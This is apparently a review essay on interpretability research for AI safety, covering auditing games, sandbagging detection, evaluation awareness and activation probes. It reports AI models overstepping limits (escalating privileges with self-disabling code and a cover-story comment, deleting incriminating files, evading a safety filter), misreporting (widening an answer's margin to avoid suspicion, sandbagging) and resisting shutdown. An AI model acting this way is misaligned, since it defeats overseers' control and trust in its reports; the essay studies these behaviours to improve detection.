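Simplicity also matters for adoption. The team warns that "if your thing is too complicated, no one will use it." Each layer of complexity adds code, settings and places for bugs, and the team found this burden heaviest for techniques that run in production.

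DeepMind's team says that, strictly speaking, it is giving up on complete reverse-engineering, but it has not abandoned the older kind of work entirely. It still recommends SAEs for discovery, and the company released its large open set of interpretability tools in the same month as the announcement. The team describes complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several and says it can't rule out success with more time and investment. Its members disagree about how much basic science to do.

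### Anthropic's change of priorities

Lindsey says Anthropic's interpretability team historically focused on a long-term programme to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. The team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. If models' time horizons double every four months, they will grow about threefold in 6 months and about 23-fold in 18, so even the medium-term projects need to produce tools that still work after the models have changed a lot.

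DeepMind's team emphasised the disappointing record of its tools, while Lindsey emphasises the demand for such tools. Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or which parts of the situation drove its decision. Interpretability is a natural way to answer these questions, and people want the answers within weeks. Lindsey also thinks the decline of written reasoning makes it more urgent to develop monitors that read activations.

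The team's main practical projects are now to detect misaligned thinking that a model does not put into words and to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes. It also continues to do basic science on how models think and how they generalise from their training. It still published work on features during the year in which its priorities were shifting. The May edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a study of how to predict which features will steer a model, and the June edition (2026) presented a new kind of SAE that works with averages over whole turns of a conversation. The team asks readers to treat these as preliminary results, like those a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

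The two teams also differ over method. In 2025, Lindsey told the DeepMind team that he found objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful during the research. His group usually picked an interesting behaviour and tried features, probes and steering until it understood what was happening. DeepMind's team considers his group unusually successful at this, but doubts that most researchers would do as well with so little structure.

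### Can interpretability reliably catch a deceptive model?

Amodei's case for interpretability assumes that a deceptive model can fake its words much more easily than its internal computations. Neel Nanda of DeepMind used to believe that this made interpretability a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but in 2025 he argued against that view. He agrees that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but he thinks people hold them to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. Interpretability tools make errors, superposition makes their results hard to read, and no one can be sure of having found everything. These problems exist even if the model doesn't try to disguise its computations.

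Nanda takes high reliability to mean roughly a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He doubts that white-box or black-box methods will reach that level for systems far more intelligent than people without a breakthrough, perhaps made with the help of AI researchers, but he admits that predicting where a research field will go is questionable. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarises him as thinking that the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability is "probably dead".

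Nanda's alternative is a portfolio of imperfect methods, in which interpretability adds evidence that other methods would miss. The benefit depends on how much the methods' failures overlap. Suppose a probe and a chain-of-thought monitor each catch 80 per cent of deceptive acts. If their failures are independent, together they will miss only 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2). If both fail on the same acts, they will still miss 20 per cent. Five equally good, independent methods would miss only about 0.03 per cent, but they would be very hard to find. Developers often train detectors on examples of deception that people already recognise, so the detectors may all miss the same unfamiliar kind. Each additional method also adds false alarms.

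I think the strongest case for white-box methods is therefore fairly modest. They are worth having even if they are no better than reading a chain of thought, as long as the two fail at different times.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has been sceptical for longer. A commenter who appears to be Hendrycks wrote under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that he had deliberately left interpretability out of his list of unsolved safety problems and that DeepMind's disappointment was entirely foreseeable. The commenter also blamed the field's reverence for Olah for keeping one approach dominant for years, and linked to a 2025 article on the "misguided quest" for mechanistic interpretability.

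In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) responds to sceptics who believe that as models become more complex, any faithful explanation of them will become too complex to be useful. He points out that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks ought to be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic and built by people. This is a fair reason to keep trying. But biologists have achieved a great deal without explaining every molecule in a cell, so the comparison supports seeking useful partial understanding at least as well as it supports seeking complete understanding.

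Other sceptics say that interpretability has not improved AI systems. Potts answers with cases in which it did. The discovery of induction heads, components that help a model continue patterns it has already seen in a text, led to better versions of a rival kind of network. Studying how models keep track of word order led to models that can handle much longer texts. Potts counts free-form analysis of networks as interpretability, and a sceptic could object that his argument depends largely on this broad definition.

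Potts concedes the most on safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, found the causes through ordinary analysis and fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis played no part. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely on a massive amount of adversarial behavioural testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail. He wrote this in August 2025, before the work on Sonnet 4.5 gave the field a better example.

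### Can a proxy task stop tracking the real aim?

The DeepMind team acknowledges that its method is vulnerable to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once people optimise for it. A lie detector that responds only to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could score very well on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives strategically. Researchers who improved the detector's score would then mistake the higher score for progress.

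The work on evaluation awareness has a subtler version of this problem. Removing the direction for evaluation awareness made Sonnet 4.5 behave worse, which suggests that the model had been hiding its true tendencies, but the direction might also have contained concepts related to misalignment, in which case removing it could have caused the bad behaviour. DeepMind's team doesn't believe this happened but thinks it is important to check.

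*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more broadly that the pragmatic approach requires interpretability to beat black-box methods on the same tasks, despite drawbacks those methods avoid. The projects that survive will be those that score well, whether or not they help anyone understand a model. The essay therefore argues that researchers should commit either to understanding models or to improving scores, because they probably can't do both.

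One commenter on the DeepMind post worries about discoveries that nobody can plan. The commenter asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small, practical improvements. Google DeepMind accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but expects too many to do so because they enjoy it.

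This last argument was about where one more researcher would be most useful, which depends on what everyone else is doing. It was stronger in 2025, when Anthropic's team was still largely committed to the long-term programme. Now that both teams have moved toward practical tools, an additional researcher with a good idea for basic science may have a better case for pursuing it. It still seems reasonable to ask for some evidence that an explanation is true. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* proposes a compromise along these lines, in which the field would track both what it understands and what that understanding allows people to do.

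### Cammarata's case for reading the neurons

Researchers built SAEs because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated meanings. Nick Cammarata's essay challenges that view, though he co-wrote some of the work that established it. If most neurons have one meaning after all, researchers could interpret them directly, without a second network to untangle them.

Cammarata's best-known example comes from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model. One of its neurons responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and for years researchers cited it as a neuron with two unrelated meanings. Cammarata now thinks cats' faces and car fronts share a V shape. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he saw the pattern in about five seconds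 after thousands of hours studying the model. He revised his essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

In language models, Cammarata often finds what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron learns one thing and then extends it to related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another responded to "pr" but also to some Bengali and to strings of apparently random characters. When Cammarata decoded the strings, he found that they contained "pr" words. These cases suggest that a neuron can look incoherent because the observer hasn't yet found the connection.

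The figures are harder to assess. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, so the 1.7 per cent from 2023 is about 5,200 neurons. The new figure of 70 per cent comes from a sample of only 500, but its margin of error is about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference.

But the two figures measure different things. In the 2023 project, a language model wrote an explanation of each neuron, and the researchers scored how well that explanation predicted the neuron's activity. The new figure depends on judging whether a neuron has one *main* meaning, allowing for minor related meanings and weak activations that don't fit. An explanation can get the main meaning right and still predict the neuron's overall activity poorly. The tools have also improved a great deal, so some of the increase is probably real, but nobody can tell how much without applying one standard to both sets of explanations.

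The results for larger models are even less comparable. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity, so a neuron that means one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative could count as two clean poles. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi warns that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not a like-for-like comparison. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, but the technical paper that should contain the details had not appeared when *I Can See Everything* was published.

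Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK, and several of the neurons that Cammarata presents as having a single meaning still seem to him to have more than one. The problem of combinations, which he illustrated with pointed objects and socks, is also large, since GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons. Most of those pairs presumably don't matter, but an auditor can't tell from a list of labels which ones do. If 2 to 4 per cent of the poles in a model with a million were unexplained, there would be 20,000 to 40,000 that could hide something dangerous.

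Cammarata argues that understanding compounds, as in a jigsaw puzzle, where each piece placed limits where the others can go. On this view, larger models may be easier to interpret, because their neurons are more specialised and more neighbouring neurons constrain each explanation. Understanding the whole network could then be easier than picking out a vague concept such as deception, which may consist of many smaller parts that nobody would know to look for. He calls the final step of the argument, that this might be most of what the field needs, highly speculative.

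Better controls would help settle the dispute. The experience with SAEs suggests running the same AI tools on a network with random weights, to see how often they find one main meaning where there is none. A more demanding test would use a model with a planted goal and compare how often two groups of auditors found it, one with only the labelled neurons and the other with probes and the model's outputs.

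## Do interpretability tools find problems in frontier models before release?

Interpretability tools have found real problems in models before Anthropic released them, and some of those findings led the company to change its training. There is much less evidence that the tools find such problems reliably. When researchers plant a flaw in a model and test whether others can find it, white-box tools often add little to questioning the model well, and they sometimes make harmless models look dangerous.

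### Looking for planted flaws

The model in Anthropic's 2025 exercise was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with the hidden aim of exploiting errors in the reward model, the program that scored its answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic made it. Researchers first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and scoring answers lower if they tell people to see a doctor. They then taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

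*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden aim. With so few teams, this result is compatible with a true success rate from about 20 to 99 per cent. The exercise is also hard to repeat, because auditors who know the answer can't search for it again.

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor because an agent can start each search afresh. They made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and gave each one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some models subtly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy, and others invent citations when asked for sources on AI safety. The researchers trained the behaviour into each model using either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They also trained every model not to confess by showing it examples of good concealment, and they penalised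 some models for confessing as well.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and usually had one extra tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The effect of adding a white-box tool, averaged over the five that the researchers tried, depended on how they had trained the model:

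| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned to conceal it | Change in success rate compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples | up 6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | Examples | less than 1 point either way |
| Documents | Examples and penalties | down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Examples and penalties | down 3.8 points |

The four groups are the same size, so the average effect across all 56 models was close to zero. Honesty steering accounts for much of this. It adds a direction meant to make the model more honest, but it cut the success rate to 22.3 per cent. The other four tools averaged roughly 39 per cent, slightly better than chat alone. Activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, were among the best of the four. SAEs gave little benefit.

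The best black-box tools did far better. In one, a second model wrote varied openings, which the target continued as plain text, without the usual chat format. With this tool the investigator succeeded in 58 per cent of runs. It succeeded in more than 80 per cent for models that had learned their behaviour from documents, probably because continuing text is close to how they learned it. In the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and penalties, no tool raised the investigator's success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat alone, and nine of the twelve lowered it.

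Extra information could make an auditor worse. Models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted effort investigating those faults. The investigator also sometimes failed to follow up on useful clues. In models that cheat on programming tests, SAEs revealed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and puzzles instead of checking for cheating.

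SAEs helped more with one of the models that express scepticism about AI regulation. The investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with SAEs, because it used features related to regulation to decide what to ask about. But two black-box tools each succeeded in 15 runs with the same model.

These results may underestimate white-box tools, because Haiku 4.5 is a small model and a stronger auditor might handle noisy evidence more sensibly. On the other hand, these flaws may have been unusually easy to find, because narrow and deliberate training tends to leave clear traces in a model's activations. The scoring also ignores false alarms, since the investigator is not penalized if nine of its ten guesses are wrong.

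### The sandbagging game

The UK AI Security Institute designed a test in which false alarms did count. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to detect sandbagging, in which a model hides how capable it is during a test. A red team made five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the blue team that had to identify the sandbagging models.

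The blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and running probes for deception, but classified only one of the five models correctly. It identified one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three that weren't sandbagging. In a second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models, and it classified two correctly. Flagging every model would also have given two correct answers, and flagging none would have given three.

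Black-box methods failed because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model so closely that their answers contained no obvious hints of sandbagging. Probes did better, correctly flagging deception in one sandbagger on many of the tests. But they also reacted to habits like double negatives, and the blue team struggled to tell which readings to trust.

The most effective method was to train a model on a single correct answer from the test. This restored the sandbagging models to full performance every time. It also improved some models that were not sandbagging, so improvement did not prove sandbagging. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do may not need that proof, because it can measure the model after the extra training. An auditor has more reason to care, because sandbagging could be a sign of other deception, according to the UK AI Security Institute's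 *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*. The institute also notes that probes and extra training both require deeper access to a model than outside evaluators often get.

Black-box tools did best in AuditBench and worst in this game. This is probably because an AuditBench model will usually reveal its flaw when asked the right question, while a good sandbagger's answers look just like a weaker model's. If so, white-box tools should be most useful when a model's outputs reveal little. This explanation is a guess from two quite different experiments. Taylor and colleagues had one blue team and ten models, including those from a practice round, which they say is too few to estimate error rates. They also trained the models directly to underperform. A model that sandbagged without being trained to might reveal this in its chain of thought, or it might adapt to the auditors' methods and be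 harder to catch.

### Does Claude Sonnet 4.5 behave well because it suspects a test?

Anthropic first used mechanistic interpretability in the tests for a system card in September 2025, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic mainly wanted to know how far the model's good behaviour depended on recognising tests. It had given the model 100 artificial scenarios with a chance to do something clearly wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. The model never did, but more than 80 per cent of the time it said that the scenario looked like a test.

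Researchers used an SAE to compare the finished model with a version from earlier in its training. Some of the features whose activity had grown most on these scenarios related to fake or suspicious content. They then chose 14 directions that might represent awareness of being tested. Ten were SAE features. The other four were differences in the model's activations between pairs of prompts, such as one stating that a fictional scenario follows and one stating that a real one does. The researchers suppressed one direction at a time and ran the scenarios again.

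Suppressing any of the directions made Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made it begin to misbehave, usually in 5 per cent of scenarios or fewer and at most in 8 or 9 per cent. In one scenario, the model played a company's AI assistant and learned that a compliance scan could expose its own misconduct. It normally refused to delete the incriminating files, but when the researchers suppressed one of the directions, it did its routine work and then deleted them. Its normal answer had not mentioned a test, so this example suggests that awareness of being tested can affect the model's behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it.

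As a control, the researchers altered the model's activations along ten random SAE features, and the model never misbehaved. This is good evidence that an arbitrary disturbance isn't enough to cause misbehaviour. But the random features matched only the strength of the other SAE features. The directions from prompt pairs had various strengths, so the control covers them less well. The researchers also adjusted the strengths by hand to find the largest effects possible without making the model incoherent.

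The effect was smaller on other tests. Misbehaviour rose from zero to one or a few cases in 50 in scenarios about sabotaging research, and stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the original scenarios and over 40 per cent of the sabotage ones, so Sonnet 4.5 did better even with its awareness of being tested suppressed. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but that some of the improvement was genuine. It added that this doesn't mean the model was scheming, since noticing a test might remind it of its principles.

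Like DeepMind's team, Anthropic thought it unlikely that the suppressed directions also contained something about ethics, because the pairs of prompts do not mention good or bad behaviour. But Anthropic could not rule this out.

Another weakness is that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on prompts resembling some of the scenarios it used to test for misbehaviour. A perfect score on a familiar kind of test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere. Anthropic left such prompts out when it trained a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, and removed some parts of the training that had accidentally encouraged models to think about tests. Opus 4.5 still mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5, but suppressing its awareness of being tested had little effect on how often it misbehaved. This is encouraging, but the researchers intervened in only one layer and the model still sometimes mentioned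 tests, so some of its unspoken awareness may have remained too.

Anthropic changed its training after the Sonnet 4.5 audit. It is unclear how much interpretability contributed to that decision, because anyone who read the transcripts could see the model talking about tests. The white-box work added evidence that the model's awareness of being tested affected its behaviour. Anthropic still released Sonnet 4.5, which it judged very likely to be one of the most trustworthy systems available, and recommended making white-box audits a standard part of testing frontier models before release.

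### Turning activations into text

Researchers who find a feature or a direction still have to work out what it means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed the natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study.

The first copy, the verbaliser, receives the activations from one point in a text, *h*, and writes a few short paragraphs describing them. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only this description and uses it to produce an estimate of the original activations, *ĥ*. Training tries to make the average reconstruction error as small as possible:

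error = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The researchers can train the reconstructor by direct correction because they have the real activations to compare with its estimates. They have no correct descriptions to show the verbaliser, so it learns by trial and error. It writes a description, the reconstructor estimates the activations from that description, and training makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors.

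At first the verbaliser produces nonsense, because it has never received activations in this form. The researchers therefore begin by training both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each point. After this stage, the reconstructions account for about 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in the activations. Full training raises this to between 60 and 80 per cent. At 70 per cent, the error is 30 per cent of what the researchers would get by guessing the average activations every time.

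A good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description, because the formula only measures whether the second model can use what the first one wrote. The two models could in principle use a private code, in which word choice or order carries information that no human reader would notice. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

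Invented details are a more serious problem in practice. In one case, the verbaliser claimed that a text about Korean historical records referred to a particular chronicle, which the text never mentioned. Such a mistake probably does little harm to the reconstruction, since the description still has the right subject. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. Deleting a true claim tends to damage a reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy for researchers to judge which individual claims to believe.

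They could measure these mistakes by checking claims against the text, but nobody can check a claim about a model's unspoken thoughts that way. The verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it might infer something plausible that was never in the activations. The researchers therefore trust general themes more than details, and trust a claim more if it recurs at several nearby points in the text. They also test important conclusions with other methods.

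For example, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the poem about the carrot that earlier researchers had given to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that Opus, like Haiku, was planning its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They then put both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to Opus's activations. About half the time, the poem then ended with "mouse" or "house". This is decent evidence that the description captured something the model was using, though a success rate of half suggests that it didn't capture everything.

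Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the tool on the Haiku model from the 2025 exercise. With it, AI auditors could discover the hidden aim without access to any of the model's training data, which agents in earlier work had needed. SAEs did not reliably help. The new tool was more useful for connecting the model's odd habits to a common cause than for finding additional habits. When the auditors could search the documents about the invented Oxford study, a simple search was enough, and the tool was almost a distraction.

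The result also depended heavily on the choice of layer. The researchers read activations from just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. When they trained the tool on a later layer, its descriptions included individual biases but not the idea that connected them. An auditor with a new model would not know in advance which layer to read, so the tool may work less well in an ordinary audit.

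Activation oracles are useful because an auditor can ask them specific questions, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a question about deception also gives the oracle a hint it can use to invent an answer. Small changes in wording also moved their oracles' scores by up to 10 percentage points. A description that mentions deception unprompted is stronger evidence, and it can raise a possibility that nobody had thought to ask about.

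### From the Opus 4.6 audit to a fault in the training data

During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the descriptions of its activations repeatedly included the idea that the user was really a native Russian speaker. The descriptions referred to Russian even for the part of the prompt before the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

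The model's fixation on the user's supposed first language made the researchers suspect that somebody had translated foreign prompts in the training data into English but left the responses in the original language. They looked and found examples. I think this is one of the best arguments for using the tool in audits, because the tool suggested an explanation that the researchers could confirm independently and that pointed to something a developer can fix.

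In another case, the evidence made the model look somewhat less bad. Auditors gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the disagreement. The descriptions suggested that it had relied on an answer it worked out in advance. They also mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. They then traced which features had influenced the answer, and this also showed the precomputed answer outweighing the calculator's.

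### Monitoring the training of Claude Mythos Preview

By April 2026, Anthropic was using interpretability on a much larger scale. While it trained Claude Mythos Preview, researchers regularly sampled the model's work and measured SAE features related to deception, unsafe behaviour, cheating and similar concepts. They flagged a transcript if a feature's strongest reading was in the top 1 per cent of a comparison set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those with innocent explanations, such as the model reading a story about deception. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

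One flagged transcript exposed a bug in a training task. The task required the model to delete files, but its designers had accidentally left out the tool to do so. The model emptied the files instead, and a feature that researchers had labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. Emptying the files worked, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions it represented as morally important.

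Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that it found this way, so the tools affected the finished model. It never used the readings as a training signal, which helps keep them useful as an independent check. But the system card describes only a few flagged episodes and does not give the share of flags that turned out to matter. With a threshold at the top 1 per cent of the comparison set, each feature would flag about 10,000 of a million similar transcripts, even if the model had no problems. Claude's sorting must therefore remove most of the false alarms without removing the real problems, so its accuracy matters as much as that of the features.

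### Explaining why a model broke the rules

Anthropic also used white-box tools to investigate incidents in which early versions of Mythos Preview misused computer systems during internal work. The tools added more in some cases than in others.

Interpretability tools added the most in a case where the model lacked permission to edit some files. It found a way to run code with privileges it was not supposed to have, and it designed the code to disable itself afterwards. A comment in the code gave a harmless reason, that this would keep later file comparisons tidy. Inside the model, features related to manipulation and concealment were active, and a verbaliser described the step as "cleanup to avoid detection". Someone who read only the comment might have believed it. Verbalisers sometimes invent things, but the active features were consistent with this description.

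In another case, the model had instructions not to read certain records, which contained the answer to its task. It saw the answer by accident and submitted it. It then widened its margin of error to avoid suspicion, writing that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Its written reasoning was enough to reveal this misconduct. The features mainly supported the conclusion that it had seen the answer by accident. None of the worrying features had been active when it wrote the search that revealed the answer, which suggested that it had not set out to cheat.

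A third case was more ambiguous. A safety filter stopped the model from putting a dangerous setting into a script, so the model tried to leave a way for the user to add the setting later. Features for evasion and secrecy became active, but the verbaliser's output described the model as thinking its workaround was legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the model knew it was getting around a check but didn't necessarily think that was wrong. The filter also blocked the workaround, without help from interpretability.

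It was harder to find out what could prevent such behaviour. In one case, the model searched for passwords and other credentials. It did this less often when researchers weakened a feature for unsafe and risky code, but also when they strengthened it, because the model was then more likely to notice the danger and refuse. In another experiment, steering the model with directions for calm and relaxed emotions made destructive actions more common, apparently because the model spent less time thinking before it acted. A developer who weakened every feature with an alarming name could therefore make a model less cautious.

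The researchers also struggled to use features to explain why training had made some kinds of misbehaviour more common. They had more success searching the training data for phrases and commands from the incidents, which sometimes led them to examples that had rewarded very similar behaviour.

Anthropic believed that these aggressive actions were much rarer and less severe in the final version, and it had not seen the cover-ups there. It withheld Mythos Preview from general release mainly because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, not because of the interpretability findings.

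### How much unspoken awareness do the tools detect?

The same audit measured how often Mythos Preview recognised tests. Researchers used a verbaliser to read the model's activations just before it began each response in their automated audits, excluding conversations that openly mentioned testing. The model showed awareness of a test in 7.6 per cent of the remaining turns, mostly without saying so, and another 9.4 per cent were ambiguous. In about 2,700 turns from ordinary coding work inside Anthropic, it showed such awareness in only seven, or roughly 0.3 per cent. The large difference suggests that the verbaliser detects something real, but its results agreed only weakly with those of a simpler probe for test awareness, so the exact percentages are not very trustworthy.

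Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this use of the tool more carefully on Opus 4.6. They sampled 50 points from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing test awareness if the description of any point mentioned a test. If each point had an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, this method would wrongly count about 39 per cent of transcripts. In practice, it counted only 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing tests. It counted more than 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 of 16 sets of test scenarios and questions, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its answers.

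As expected, the measure also fell or stayed the same when the researchers rewrote test questions to sound like real requests, and rose when they strengthened the direction for awareness. But on a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the tool found less awareness than the model expressed openly, probably because 50 points are a small sample of a very long answer. The researchers recommend using the measure to compare tests, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested. Anthropic's later score of 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2 measures something different, whether awareness had affected a concrete choice, so it does not show a rise from 7.6 per cent.

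### Can an audit finish in time?

Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review, its first, before letting its staff widely use an early version of Mythos Preview. Training a new natural language autoencoder in that time would be difficult. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google that is probably much smaller than Mythos, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Developers can reduce the delay by training the autoencoder on an early version of a model. It appears to keep working on later versions, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not study this carefully.

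The tool is also slow to run. It writes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for every point it describes. Reading every point becomes impractical in transcripts of more than about 10,000 tokens, so auditors must choose which parts to read. Probes and SAEs take much less compute, so it might make sense to use them to pick out suspicious passages and run the natural language autoencoder only on those.

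### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

Published work from OpenAI and Google DeepMind shows less directly what white-box tools contribute to a release. OpenAI found its "misaligned persona" features in models it had deliberately trained on bad advice, and its evidence on GPT-6 Astra's monitorability mostly concerned written reasoning. Google DeepMind explained Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to shutdown without white-box tools.

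These findings are useful, but outsiders can't learn from them what white-box tools found in a finished model or what the company did about it. Anthropic reports at least some of this in its system cards, although it chooses which cases to describe and evaluates its own work.

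## How did activation probes get into running products?

Activation probes have gone further into products than any other white-box tool. Google says its research on probes informed the probes that now screen requests to Gemini for misuse, and Anthropic has built a safeguard for Claude in which a probe checks every exchange. Both companies could already use a second language model for this job, but running one on all traffic is expensive, and a probe costs almost nothing.

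These probes are meant to detect users who want help with something dangerous, such as a cyberattack or a chemical weapon, not deceit by the model itself, which is harder to detect.

### The arithmetic of a probe

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

*z* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

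Here the *h* values are the model's activations at one token, the *w* values are the probe's weights, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts the weights and the constant to fit examples labelled harmful or harmless. The second line is the sigmoid function, which turns a large positive total into a number near 1 and a large negative total into one near 0. The safeguard acts if *p* is above a threshold the developer chooses.

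Suppose a model has three neurons whose activations are 0.8, 0 and 0.35. If the probe's weights are 2, −1 and 3 and its constant is −2, then *z* is 0.65 and *p* is about 0.66. A developer would flag this text with a threshold of 0.5 but not with a threshold of 0.9.

The model already computes its activations to produce an answer, so the probe adds only one multiplication and one addition per activation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe that reads all 46 layers of a model with 4,096 activations per layer. The probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (2 × 46 × 4,096). A separate classifier with four billion weights needs about eight billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

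### Why Google's first probes failed on long texts

In January 2026, Google DeepMind researchers described their attempt to build probes good enough for Gemini. The probes had to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, which is difficult because many legitimate security requests look similar. For example, a student might ask how hackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach, or a programmer might ask to have some code checked for weaknesses.

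The researchers trained their probes on activations from a layer halfway through the model, using only 3,175 examples. All but 41 of these were short single requests. But people also give Gemini whole codebases, and the ordinary long inputs in the tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averaged over all the tokens missed about 14 per cent of short harmful requests and 99 per cent of long ones.

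The averaging causes this failure. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had noted in 2025, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, that the dangerous part of a long input may be so small that the rest outweighs it. Suppose a harmful passage has 100 tokens that each score 4, every other token scores −2, and the probe flags any text with an average score above 0. In a text of 200 tokens, the average is 1, so the probe flags it. In a text of 100,000 tokens, the average is −1.99, so the probe misses the same passage.

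Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this, since the highest score is 4 in both texts. But then a single stray token can cause a false alarm, and a long text is more likely to contain one. A compromise is to average over short stretches and take the highest of those averages. With stretches of ten tokens, the harmful passage still scores 4, but a stretch with one stray token scoring 6 and nine tokens scoring −2 averages −1.2.

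The probe that Google's researchers selected for further experiments works roughly like this, except that its averages give more weight to some tokens than to others. Such a probe is called an attention probe. The results show the same tradeoff:

| Classifier | False alarms on ordinary short requests | False alarms on ordinary long requests | Short harmful requests missed | Long harmful requests missed |
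|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the whole text | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe, weighted average over the whole text | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Probe using the maximum over tokens | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% |
| Selected probe, highest of many short averages | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, as the classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

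The researchers also tried training an attention probe on long texts. It missed only 1.3 per cent of the long harmful requests, but training cost 22 times as much, largely because the activations for so many tokens did not fit in the chips' memory. The selected probe did nearly as well without training on any long texts, which makes it much more practical for a company that will need a new probe for each new model.

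### Asking a language model only in doubtful cases

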